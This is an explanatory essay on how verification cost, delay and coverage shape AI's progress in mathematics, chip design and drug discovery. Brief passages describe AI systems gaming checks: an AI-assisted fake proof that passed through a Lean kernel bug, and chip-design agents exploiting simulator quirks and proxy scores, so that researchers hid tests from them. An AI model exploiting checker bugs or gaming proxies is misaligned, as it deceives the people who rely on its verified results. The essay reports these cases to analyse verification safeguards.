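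Seventeen withdrawals and revisions out of 722 is 2.4%, but this counts only errors serious enough to act on and easy enough to find within days. Liu, who works on the AI proof-checking system OSVerify, reports that it found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. A proof assistant's kernel would have caught a sign error that breaks an argument, so the unformalised results are the ones that still need a referee.

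These manuscripts also show that AI can do mathematics without a proof assistant. Aletheia worked in prose, as did the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Mechanical checkers therefore cannot be the only reason AI made early progress in mathematics. Correctness in mathematics is objective even when a person does the checking, and a model can practise on problems with known answers.

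### When finding the proof is the costly part

Adamczewski and Bloom measured the cost of finding a proof when checking it is nearly free. They chose 68 conjectures from Bloom's website, each interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. Including failed attempts, a solution at that rate costs about $10,000 on average.

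In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five solved conjectures. One was perhaps Erdős's first serious problem, by his own description, from 1931. The problem is how small the largest number can be in a set of n numbers, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, where every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős expected it to grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, and the AI disproved this. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. Two of the five were solved in only one of three attempts, so repeated attempts helped, as they should when the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer.

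The Navier–Stokes problem took far more work. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science. If all of them worked throughout, that is about a century of work for one agent. Liu puts the Lean version of the proof at about 230,000 lines.

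Checking code of that length is quick by comparison. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, more than seventy times as many. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. So for hard problems with a clear formal statement, the bottleneck is again generating proofs. This fits the forecast for areas where checking is quick, but it also means that computing budgets and good ideas determine how fast such problems are solved.

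OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory shows how much checking can remain when the statement to be proved is less clear. Physicists use this theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but mathematicians lacked a proof that it is well defined. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced one. It kept the 1,147-page document private while a committee of five outside experts examined it. The committee wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. In November, the committee accepted the result and published the Lean code with an assessment.

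In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit argues that OpenAI's formal result proves only "weak existence", meaning that some limiting theory exists. The official description of the prize problem excludes such a proof unless the solver also establishes properties of that theory. The kernel cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every line of the code and still disagree about whether its last line establishes the "existence of Yang–Mills theory".

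### Importance, understanding and credit

Even when everyone agrees on what a theorem means, the kernel checks only some of what mathematicians value in a proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the paper could advance the field after serious rewriting. Both mathematicians commented within two weeks of the announcement, and understanding a human proof of that length can take much longer.

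AI may also speed up the explaining. Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to produce explanatory documents from it. But somebody has to judge whether an explanation is accurate and illuminating, which no proof assistant can do.

The Navier–Stokes work led to a dispute over credit. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress with Alpöge on the same problem. They were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. A formal proof does not record where its ideas came from. Feng and colleagues raise a related worry about "subconscious plagiarism", in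 which a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone recognising the source.

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, made the broadest criticism in a lecture at Caltech on October 9, 2026. Tao argued that solving problems is a means to other ends, and that further blind optimisation for it is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses that help people explore, and said that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution. An AI that goes straight to the solution removes the reason to explore. Adamczewski and Bloom also concede that their own test measures solving problems but not finding them, which is the harder part in much of mathematics.

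Many people who use a theorem need only know that it is true. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) had AI write proofs about cryptographic code, whose users want the code to be correct and don't need to appreciate the proof. Mathematicians often want the same assurance. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify every result their own work depends on. A counterexample can also save years of wasted effort before anyone understands why it works. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found one to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, an old claim about when a polynomial map has an inverse. Liu notes that others verified it by machine within a day, after which nobody needed to try to prove the conjecture in that form.

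Tao's argument is about the health of mathematics and this reply is about the use of its results, so both can be right. The forecast depends on what mathematicians accept. They increasingly accept that a theorem is true if a proof assistant's kernel has checked it, but they still expect a paper to contain a human account. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the start-up Axiom's system can return a machine-checked proof for an open problem in roughly 24 hours, but that mathematicians write the accompanying explanation. Bloom likewise describes his informal write-ups of the solved Erdős conjectures as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. Mathematics is therefore partly automated if the accepted result is a theorem, but much less so if it is a publication.

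### Mathematics on the six measures

Mathematics has two checkers with opposite strengths:

| Measure | Lean's kernel | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Money per check | Computing time | Specialists' time |
| Waiting time | About a day for 17 million lines | Weeks to years for a major proof |
| Parallel capacity | As many as there are computers | A few specialists per topic |
| Error rates | Very few false accepts | More false accepts in long proofs |
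| Resistance to gaming | High, apart from software bugs | Depends on how closely they read |
| Coverage | Whether the formal statement follows from the axioms | Also meaning, novelty and importance |

The kernel's record on errors and gaming is good but not perfect. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean accepted the invalid proof because of a bug in the kernel. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account that they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. Lean's release notes (2026) add that the bug worked even against Comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)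 describes another bug, outside the kernel, that made a fake proof appear on screen as checked.

AI helps to find such bugs, but a system optimised to pass the check could learn to exploit them. Mathematical results are unusually easy to recheck, however. Once the kernel is repaired, anyone can run every old proof through it using only computing time, whereas a drug company that discovers a fault in its test has to repeat the experiments.

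False rejections are a bigger limitation. Lean's shared library holds more than 270,000 theorems, according to Lean (2026), but Feng and colleagues estimate that only a tiny proportion of the research literature has been formalized. An AI system may find a correct argument and still fail because it would first have to rebuild a standard result that the library lacks. Some fields are also easier to formalize than others. Number theory and combinatorics have many short, precise statements, while Liu points out that some geometric arguments in topology are hard to write down rigorously at all. AI is therefore likely to automate mathematics unevenly, even though everyone can use the same kernel.

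The other limit is how much work human experts can review. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research problems, thirty experts refereed 39 solutions, with two or three experts on each. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would have needed between about 1,400 and 2,200 reviews. When a result has a formal proof, Lean removes most of the line-by-line checking, but experts still have to read the statement, search for earlier work and decide whether the theorem matters. If that took four hours per result, the 300 formalised results would take one person 30 forty-hour weeks. The more than 400 results without a formal proof would still need full refereeing.

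## Chip design

Chip designers write most of a chip's logic as code, so a computer can test it and sometimes prove it correct, as with a formal theorem. But the chip eventually has to be manufactured, and a mistake that reaches the factory costs far more to fix than a failed proof. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. Estimates often put checking at more than half of the spending.

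### From code to silicon

A chip starts as a specification of what it should do. Engineers turn this into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between the chip's memory cells at each tick of its clock. Software converts the code into logic gates and arranges the gates and their wiring into a layout. The factory uses the layout to make masks, the patterned plates for printing circuits onto silicon.

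Engineers first simulate the code, using a program that runs it on test inputs and compares the results with a trusted reference. When Krishna and colleagues' AI agent tested a small processor this way, the processor wrote a number to the wrong place. The agent traced the fault to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump in the program it was running.

Formal checks cover every possible input without trying each one. Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a circuit behave identically, such as the original code and the gates that software generates from it. Property checking proves that a circuit always obeys a stated rule, such as answering every request within ten clock cycles.

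Timing analysis adds up the delays along each route a signal can take between memory cells. The slowest route, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. If it takes 1.25 nanoseconds, the clock can tick at most 800 million times a second. Power analysis estimates how much electricity the chip will use, and layout checks confirm that the wires are wide enough and far enough apart for the factory to print them.

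In emulation, engineers load the design onto special hardware, often field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits they can rewire. This is much faster than simulation. *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) puts software simulation of a processor in the range of thousands of instructions per second and FPGAs in the range of millions. The paper's benchmark suite has 30 trillion instructions. Running it on one machine would take about 95 years at 10,000 instructions per second and about five weeks at 10 million.

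At tape-out, the design team sends the layout to the factory. When the chips come back, engineers test them with real software at different voltages and temperatures. A serious flaw means a respin, in which the team corrects the design, pays for new masks and waits for new chips.

Costs and waiting times vary enormously with the size of the design, but these are typical:

| Stage | Main cost | Waiting time | What it misses |
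|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Server time | Seconds for one test, weeks for a full round | Cases nobody ran |
| Formal checks | Server time, specialists to write the rules | Minutes to days | Rules nobody wrote, blocks too large to prove |
| Timing and power analysis | Server time, software licences | Hours to days | Wrong logic, errors in the factory's data |
| Layout rules | Server time, software licences | Hours to days | Wrong logic, unforeseen manufacturing effects |
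| Emulation | Special hardware, up to millions of dollars | Days to weeks | Heat, electrical noise and true signal delays |
| Tape-out and manufacture | Masks and wafers | Months | Gives no verdict until the chips return |
| Tests on finished chips | Laboratory time | Weeks to months | Rare faults, slow ageing |

One set of masks at the 2-nanometre generation costs more than $30 million, according to an estimate cited in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Because masks are so expensive, teams use inexpensive checks far more often than expensive ones. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents extending a simple processor ran 115 simulations, prepared 40 versions for an FPGA and made only 4 runs on a physical board.

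### Why checking takes half the project

Even a small circuit has too many possible inputs to test them all. A unit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and testing every pair at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Krishna and colleagues' agent generated 918,000 tests for such a unit, including edge cases where these circuits tend to fail. Those tests covered roughly one pair in 20 trillion.

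Memory makes the problem much worse, because a chip's response also depends on what it has stored. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a small chip that Jason Hickey designed with AI agents. The chip's first submitted version had 902 one-bit memory cells, which together have more than 10²⁷¹ possible states. Most of these states can never occur or make no difference, but somebody has to work out which ones matter.

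Formal checks avoid counting through the states, but they cannot show that the specification is right. Krishna and colleagues' processor specification limited the average number of clock ticks per instruction. Without that limit, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor that would still have passed any test of correct answers. Human teams also have trouble with specifications. Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2022) found that design errors were the main cause of functional flaws, and that changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications were also common causes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys attributes 70% of respins in the 2024 edition of the survey to design errors that followed specification changes.

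A chip can also fail even when every part meets its own specification. Suppose a power-saving unit switches off a block of memory after a millisecond without use, but the chip's built-in software relies on the block being available at any time. The unit and the software each pass their own tests, but the chip freezes when the software tries to use the block while it is off. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that such interactions between hardware and software increasingly determine whether a chip works.

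The latest survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that checking took roughly half of project time and that most projects were late. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of the custom-chip group reported a chip that was ready for production the first time it was manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. The 5% amounts to about 16 people if all 320 answered.

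The longer decline is less certain. The figure was around 30% for two decades and 24% in 2022, but Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024. The 2026 group also included more people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially hard to check. A respin doesn't always mean that the checks failed, either, since Semiconductor Engineering reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Still, teams normally tape out only when earlier checks have made them confident enough to spend the money, and 95% of these teams then had to change something.

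AI has not yet reversed the decline in the share of chips that work when first manufactured. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants used AI or machine learning for checking beyond the trial stage, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Chips also became more complex over the same period, so the survey cannot show whether the share would have fallen further without AI.

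### What AI agents have designed

In 2025, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system that rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best on automatic tests, to improve an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI processors. Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit, which helps multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits. For example, a result that never exceeds 15 fits in four bits, so a fifth would waste space and power. Google's designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in a forthcoming processor. The *AlphaEvolve* paper (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that software used later in Google's design process had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip might have been no different without AlphaEvolve.

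Other projects have produced whole designs. In 2023, researchers at NYU Tandon designed a simple processor in conversation with the language model GPT-4 and had it manufactured. By 2026, agents could work for days with far less guidance. Krishna and colleagues' company, Verkor, used agents to build the VerCore processor from a 219-word specification, and later to build VerTQ, an accelerator for running language models. Cui and colleagues at Berkeley had agents improve BOOM, an open-source processor that people had developed for more than a decade, and named the result BLOOM. Redwood Nano, an AI accelerator from the start-up Architect Labs, is still a prototype, according to Peddie in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

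| Design | Scale | Time | Main functional check | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | Simple five-stage processor | 12 hours | Agreement with a reference simulator | Layout only |
| VerTQ | 5,129 arithmetic units | 80 hours | Simulation with data from a language model | Layout for an FPGA |
| Hickey's chip | 11,212 logic cells | Five weeks | Lean proofs and equivalence checks | Chips expected in May 2027 |
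| BLOOM | Advanced processor core | Under a month | 30 trillion instructions | Ran on an FPGA |
| Redwood Nano | AI accelerator | Under two weeks | AI-written tests | Runs on an FPGA |

None of the five 2026 designs existed as a finished chip when its makers reported it. In June, Architect Labs expected AI-generated designs to reach tape-out on leading-edge processes later in the year, but according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*, nobody had independently verified this. The company also says that Redwood beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small AI computer (Buntz 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*).

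The checks on these designs differ greatly in coverage. Krishna and colleagues report how many tests they ran, but not what share of the design's possible behaviour the tests exercised. VerTQ is meant to help language models handle long texts, but Verkor had few simulation servers and could test the full model on only 64 tokens (word fragments) of text. That test would have missed a fault that appears only after a few hundred tokens. Verkor suggests that more hardware would allow samples of around 32,000 tokens.

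Hickey went further by having AI agents prove parts of the design correct in Lean. But in the first submitted version, only 288 of the 902 memory cells came from code generated from Lean-checked definitions. Agents wrote the code for the rest directly. Lean had no general way to read chip-design code, so equivalence checks were used to compare the code with the gates. Hickey's chip joined a shared production run, which splits the cost of masks among many small designs. Submissions closed in September 2026, and the wait for the chips is eight months, far longer than the five weeks the design took.

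BLOOM shows that even fully automatic checks can be slow. One round of proposing, building and measuring a new version of the design took 41 hours, most of it spent on evaluation rather than the agents' own work. Simulation time doubled as the design grew.

Companies that sell design software report much larger time savings. Cadence says its agents will cut a typical five-week round of checking at Nvidia to less than a day, according to Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026). The announcement also says that thousands of Nvidia engineers use billions of hours of computing a year on such tests, so faster checking could be very valuable. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) found that all the figures in this market come from vendors or their customers. In March, Synopsys reported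 that agents could get from a specification to checked RTL code twice as fast as a team of people, or up to five times as fast in select cases. In July, it reported a speed-up of up to 50 times on a similar task, but compared with its own older software. Because the baselines differ, the two results don't show how much the agents improved.

The gains also shrink after the RTL stage. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that some layout tools take days to weeks to run, so an agent may wait that long to learn whether one change helped. Synopsys plans to make its agents generally available by the end of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports that people will still control the approval checkpoints.

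Experts still steer and approve the work, so the share of commercial chips designed automatically is probably close to zero. Verkor says human review is its main bottleneck. Hickey was involved for about 37 hours of a measured period of nearly five days, and left all irreversible steps, such as submitting the design, to humans.

Expert approval can be worth the money even when the automatic checks are good. If masks cost $30 million, a $1 million review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a respin by more than 3.3 percentage points, before counting months of delay. An error in an FPGA design costs much less to fix, because engineers can load a corrected design. Companies should therefore be willing to trust AI with FPGA designs earlier than with custom chips, even though both go through many of the same checks.

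### Fast scores and finished layouts

A dispute over a Google paper shows what can go wrong when agents optimise a proxy. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Completing and measuring a layout after every attempt would have taken too long, so during training the system used a proxy score that combined estimated wire length with how crowded the blocks and wires were.

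Outside researchers could not repeat the main comparison because it used Google's confidential processor designs. In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method on public designs. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method, often did better. The team also found that the proxy score correlated only weakly with measurements of the finished layouts. Other critics, including the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, argued that the original paper had not compared the system with strong enough alternatives.

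Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not run the method properly. They said the team had used much less computing power, stopped some training too early and skipped pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier chips. They also objected that the test designs used older manufacturing technology, and noted that Google had used the system's layouts in three generations of its AI processors. *Nature* did not retract the original paper, but published an addendum to it in 2024.

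Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they worked, but it doesn't show whether another method would have produced better ones. Testing that would require finished layouts of the same blocks from each method, made with the same amount of computing. Critics and defenders each had measurements that the other side considered unfair or could not check.

Cui and colleagues reported both kinds of measurement for BLOOM, and they differed widely. They first had their agents maximise the number of instructions completed per clock tick. One version completed 74% more than the original, but its critical path was 2.5 times as long. This required a slower clock, which would have made the processor about 30% slower overall. The agents improved real speed only after the researchers changed the target to time per instruction.

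The new target was still a proxy, because it relied on timing data for an old, openly documented 130-nanometre process. Based on that data, BLOOM was 2.34 times as fast as the original. When the researchers tried a commercial 16-nanometre process, BLOOM's critical path was about 14% longer than the original's. If its gain in instructions per tick carries over, BLOOM would be about 1.6 times as fast as the original on that process. The agents could not correct for this because the factory's data was confidential. Chip design may therefore remain harder to automate for outside AI developers than for companies that have both the agents and the factory's data.

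### Circuit design and manufacturing research

Circuit designers mostly take the factory's process as given, while process researchers try to improve it, for instance with new materials, smaller transistors or better ways to etch silicon. They check their work physically, by processing test wafers, measuring the structures on them and counting how many chips work. They may also run chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) or more to estimate how they will age.

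Simulators can rule out many poor recipes before anyone uses a wafer, and Synopsys's new agents cover simulation of manufacturing processes and devices. But researchers have to calibrate the simulators with real measurements, which they lack for a material nobody has used before. Researchers can also stop some experiments after a few manufacturing steps, which gives an answer sooner but doesn't show how later steps affect the result.

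| Measure | Circuit design | Process research |
|---|---|---|
| Money per check | Mostly server time, then up to tens of millions for masks | Wafers, factory time and measuring equipment |
| Waiting time | Seconds to weeks before tape-out, months after it | Days for a few steps, months for a full batch |
| Parallel capacity | As many simulations as servers and licences allow | Limited by factory equipment |
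| Error rates | Very low for formal proofs, but most chips still need a respin | Rare defects can escape small samples |
| Resistance to gaming | High for formal proofs, lower for simulators and proxy scores | High for finished chips, lower for simulators |
| Coverage | Good for stated rules, weak for the system as a whole | Real physical behaviour, but only under the tested conditions |

The forecast therefore puts circuit design well ahead of process research. Within circuit design, it favours small blocks with a precise reference, such as an adder or an encryption unit, over complete chips. Tests will also need safeguards against agents taking shortcuts. Cui and colleagues warn that agents exploit quirks in simplified simulators much more than people working in good faith do. They kept BLOOM's tests where the agents could not read or change them, and required every version to be a design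 that software could turn into real gates.

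## Drug discovery

Testing a drug in patients takes years, compared with the months chip designers wait for results from the factory. A drug candidate goes through a series of tests, each slower and more expensive than the last but a more direct measure of whether the drug helps people. AI is already good at producing molecules that do well in the early tests, but the late ones need human volunteers. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the whole process at 10 to 15 years and the approval rate for drugs that enter human trials at about 7.9%.

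### From computer prediction to approval

Most programmes start with a target, usually a protein whose activity the drug should change. Computer models take minutes or hours to predict which molecules will bind to the target and which are likely to be toxic. Researchers then make the best candidates and test them on cells, which takes days or weeks because cells need time to grow and respond.

Animal tests show how the body absorbs the drug, what dose is harmful and whether the drug helps against an artificial version of the disease. They usually take months. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that breeding mice with the right genes can take many months, and that some diseases can't be usefully measured until the animals have aged.

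Treatments that work in animals often don't work in people. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials in humans. The rest didn't necessarily all fail, since a company may drop a promising idea for lack of money. But for stroke, heavy investment in animal research has produced no evidence that the results transfer to patients, according to the same review.

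Human trials come in three phases. The table combines the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) typical figures, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, with pass rates from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*:

| Stage | People | Duration | Pass rate (FDA) | Pass rate (review) | What sets the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | 70% | 52% | Mostly biology |
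| Phase 2: first signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 29% | Biology and recruitment |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | 54%, including approval | Recruitment, then biology |
| Regulator's decision | None | About 6 months if urgent | Not given | Included above | Regulation |

The 54% covers everything after phase 2 and is derived from the review's overall success rate of 8.1%. Multiplying the FDA's rates gives an overall success rate of about 6%. The two sources differ considerably on phase 3, but in both, about two thirds of drugs or more fail phase 2. Cancer drugs have a lower success rate. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a less than 5% chance of passing all three phases, which take an average of 10.8 years.

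Estimates of the total cost per approved drug range from about $879 million to $2.6 billion. The higher estimate comes from a 2016 study by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, which put average direct spending per compound at about $25 million in phase 1, $59 million in phase 2 and $255 million in phase 3. The totals are much higher because they also include spending on failed drugs and the returns the money could have earned elsewhere during development.

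### Biology, recruitment and regulation

Biology accounts for part of the wait for results in trials for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). IPF is a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within three to four years. Trials usually measure success by forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It declines slowly, so large trials treat each patient for 52 weeks.

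Recruiting patients for a trial can take longer than treating them. Celea Therapeutics began a phase 3 trial in July 2026 and expects results in the second half of 2029, three years or more later. Treatment takes one year of that time, and recruiting about 1,100 people in more than 30 countries takes most of the rest. Rein Therapeutics (2026) treated the first patient in a phase 2 trial in March and planned to finish recruiting by mid-2027. By June, about 100 days later, it had enrolled 16 of roughly 120 patients. At that pace recruitment would take two years, although the company was still opening new sites.

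Regulators also add delays. Rein needed FDA clearance before it could resume its programme. In September 2026 the FDA accepted an application for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, under its faster "priority" procedure, and the decision should come in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Blekhman also points to ethics approvals and contracts between universities, each of which can take months.

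Some of the time in clinical development falls between trials. The FDA's typical stage lengths add up to no more than about seven years, but the median for clinical development is 8.3 years. Companies have to analyse the last trial, then plan and fund the next. Celea, for example, began its phase 3 trial only after raising $180 million.

### If everything before human trials took no time

Even if discovery were instant, drugs would still have to go through trials, which take a median of 8.3 years. At that median, a 10-year programme would be only 1.2 times as fast and a 15-year programme 1.8 times as fast. The same calendar limit applies to any field with unavoidable waiting.

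Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a more realistic example of the time AI could save. Insilico used generative AI to identify the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. If trials then take 8.3 years, saving three years shortens the programme from 12.8 years to 9.8, making it 1.3 times as fast.

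Rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2021 and phase 3 in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if things go well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The drug would then have spent about eight to nine years in human trials, close to the median for a drug.

These calculations are for a drug that succeeds. Most candidates fail, and failures account for most of the cost of research, so a company could gain more by choosing better candidates than by finding them sooner.

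### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models how well companies choose compounds. Each compound has a score Y from a cheap test, such as a cell assay, and a score R for how well it would do by the final standard, such as success in patients. The correlation between Y and R is the test's predictive validity. If it is 1, the test ranks compounds exactly as the trials would, and if it is 0, choosing by the test is no better than choosing at random.

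The company takes forward every compound that scores above a cut-off y, and a compound works if its true score is above r. The share of chosen compounds that work is

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y).

Testing more compounds allows a stricter cut-off, so that the company can take the best 1 in 10,000 instead of the best 1 in 1,000. If both scores follow a bell curve and 1% of all compounds would work, the formula gives these success rates:

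| Correlation with the true outcome | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

If a company's test has a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many compounds raises its success rate from 14% to 21%. Improving the correlation to 0.5 instead raises the success rate to 23% with no extra compounds. Improving it to 0.6 raises the rate to 35%, more than the company would get by testing a hundred times as many compounds at 0.4. With a correlation of only 0.1, testing a hundred times as many compounds barely raises the success rate.

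Running several mediocre tests in a row is a poor substitute for one good test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates would succeed and a tenth exceed each test's cut-off. Finding one success takes 14 candidates with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. A smaller share of the candidates selected by the two or three weaker tests would also succeed.

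A second test can make the choice of drug candidates worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly predicts how patients respond. An AI model that predicts cell assay results almost perfectly may have this problem. It saves the price of the assay but shares the assay's weakness as a guide to human disease.

Companies rarely know how good their tests are. To measure predictive validity precisely, they would have to give people a large number of compounds, including ones that had failed in cell tests. Scannell and Bosley therefore call any estimate of it an educated guess. Their results also depend on the distribution of scores they assumed, and some of the other distributions they tried gave different answers.

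### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, so the cost per drug rose nearly a hundredfold. Scannell and co-authors named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

The tools improved over much of this period. Chemists in the 1980s and 1990s became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests became worse at predicting which drugs would work in patients, and that this cancelled out the gains. Once the best tests have led to effective drugs for a disease, companies have less reason to keep using them, and research moves to diseases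 for which only poor tests exist.

This is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the average quality of tests over sixty years. Other causes probably contributed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites the rising cost of recruiting and monitoring patients, and the growing number of existing drugs that a new one has to improve on. The second cause also fits the model, because a higher standard for success makes good candidates rarer. In support of the hypothesis, Scannell and Bosley attribute a rise in approvals from about 2012 to better tests for particular cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

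If they are right, AI that only generates more candidates will repeat the experience of the past sixty years. AI has to improve the correlation to do better.

### What AI-discovered drugs have achieved

In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two AI systems whose suggestions had worked in cells. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which also suggested the liver fibrosis drugs that Peltz tested, proposed treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. These treatments showed promise on cancer cell lines. Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams said their candidates still needed preclinical and clinical tests.

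Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear debris. *Robin* (2025) reports that ripasudil did this best of the compounds the team tested. The laboratory changed the proposed experiment. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, it used beads instead of real retinal debris and a standard cell line instead of fresh donor cells, because these were quicker to obtain. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, reports later validation in primary human retinal cells, a better but still imperfect proxy. People steered the work as well as running the experiments, since experts had to write detailed instructions before Robin's data analysis was reliable.

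Rentosertib has passed a harder test, a phase 2a trial that gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that average lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the averages.

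A much larger trial of admilparant, another IPF drug but not one on the tracker's list of AI drugs, shows how uncertain such results can be. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the trial followed about 1,255 adults for 52 weeks. The 60-milligram dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the effect of the 120-milligram dose was not statistically significant. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for the same length of time, with main results due around October 2029. GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI, is in two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people. The company expects to recruit until the first half of 2028.

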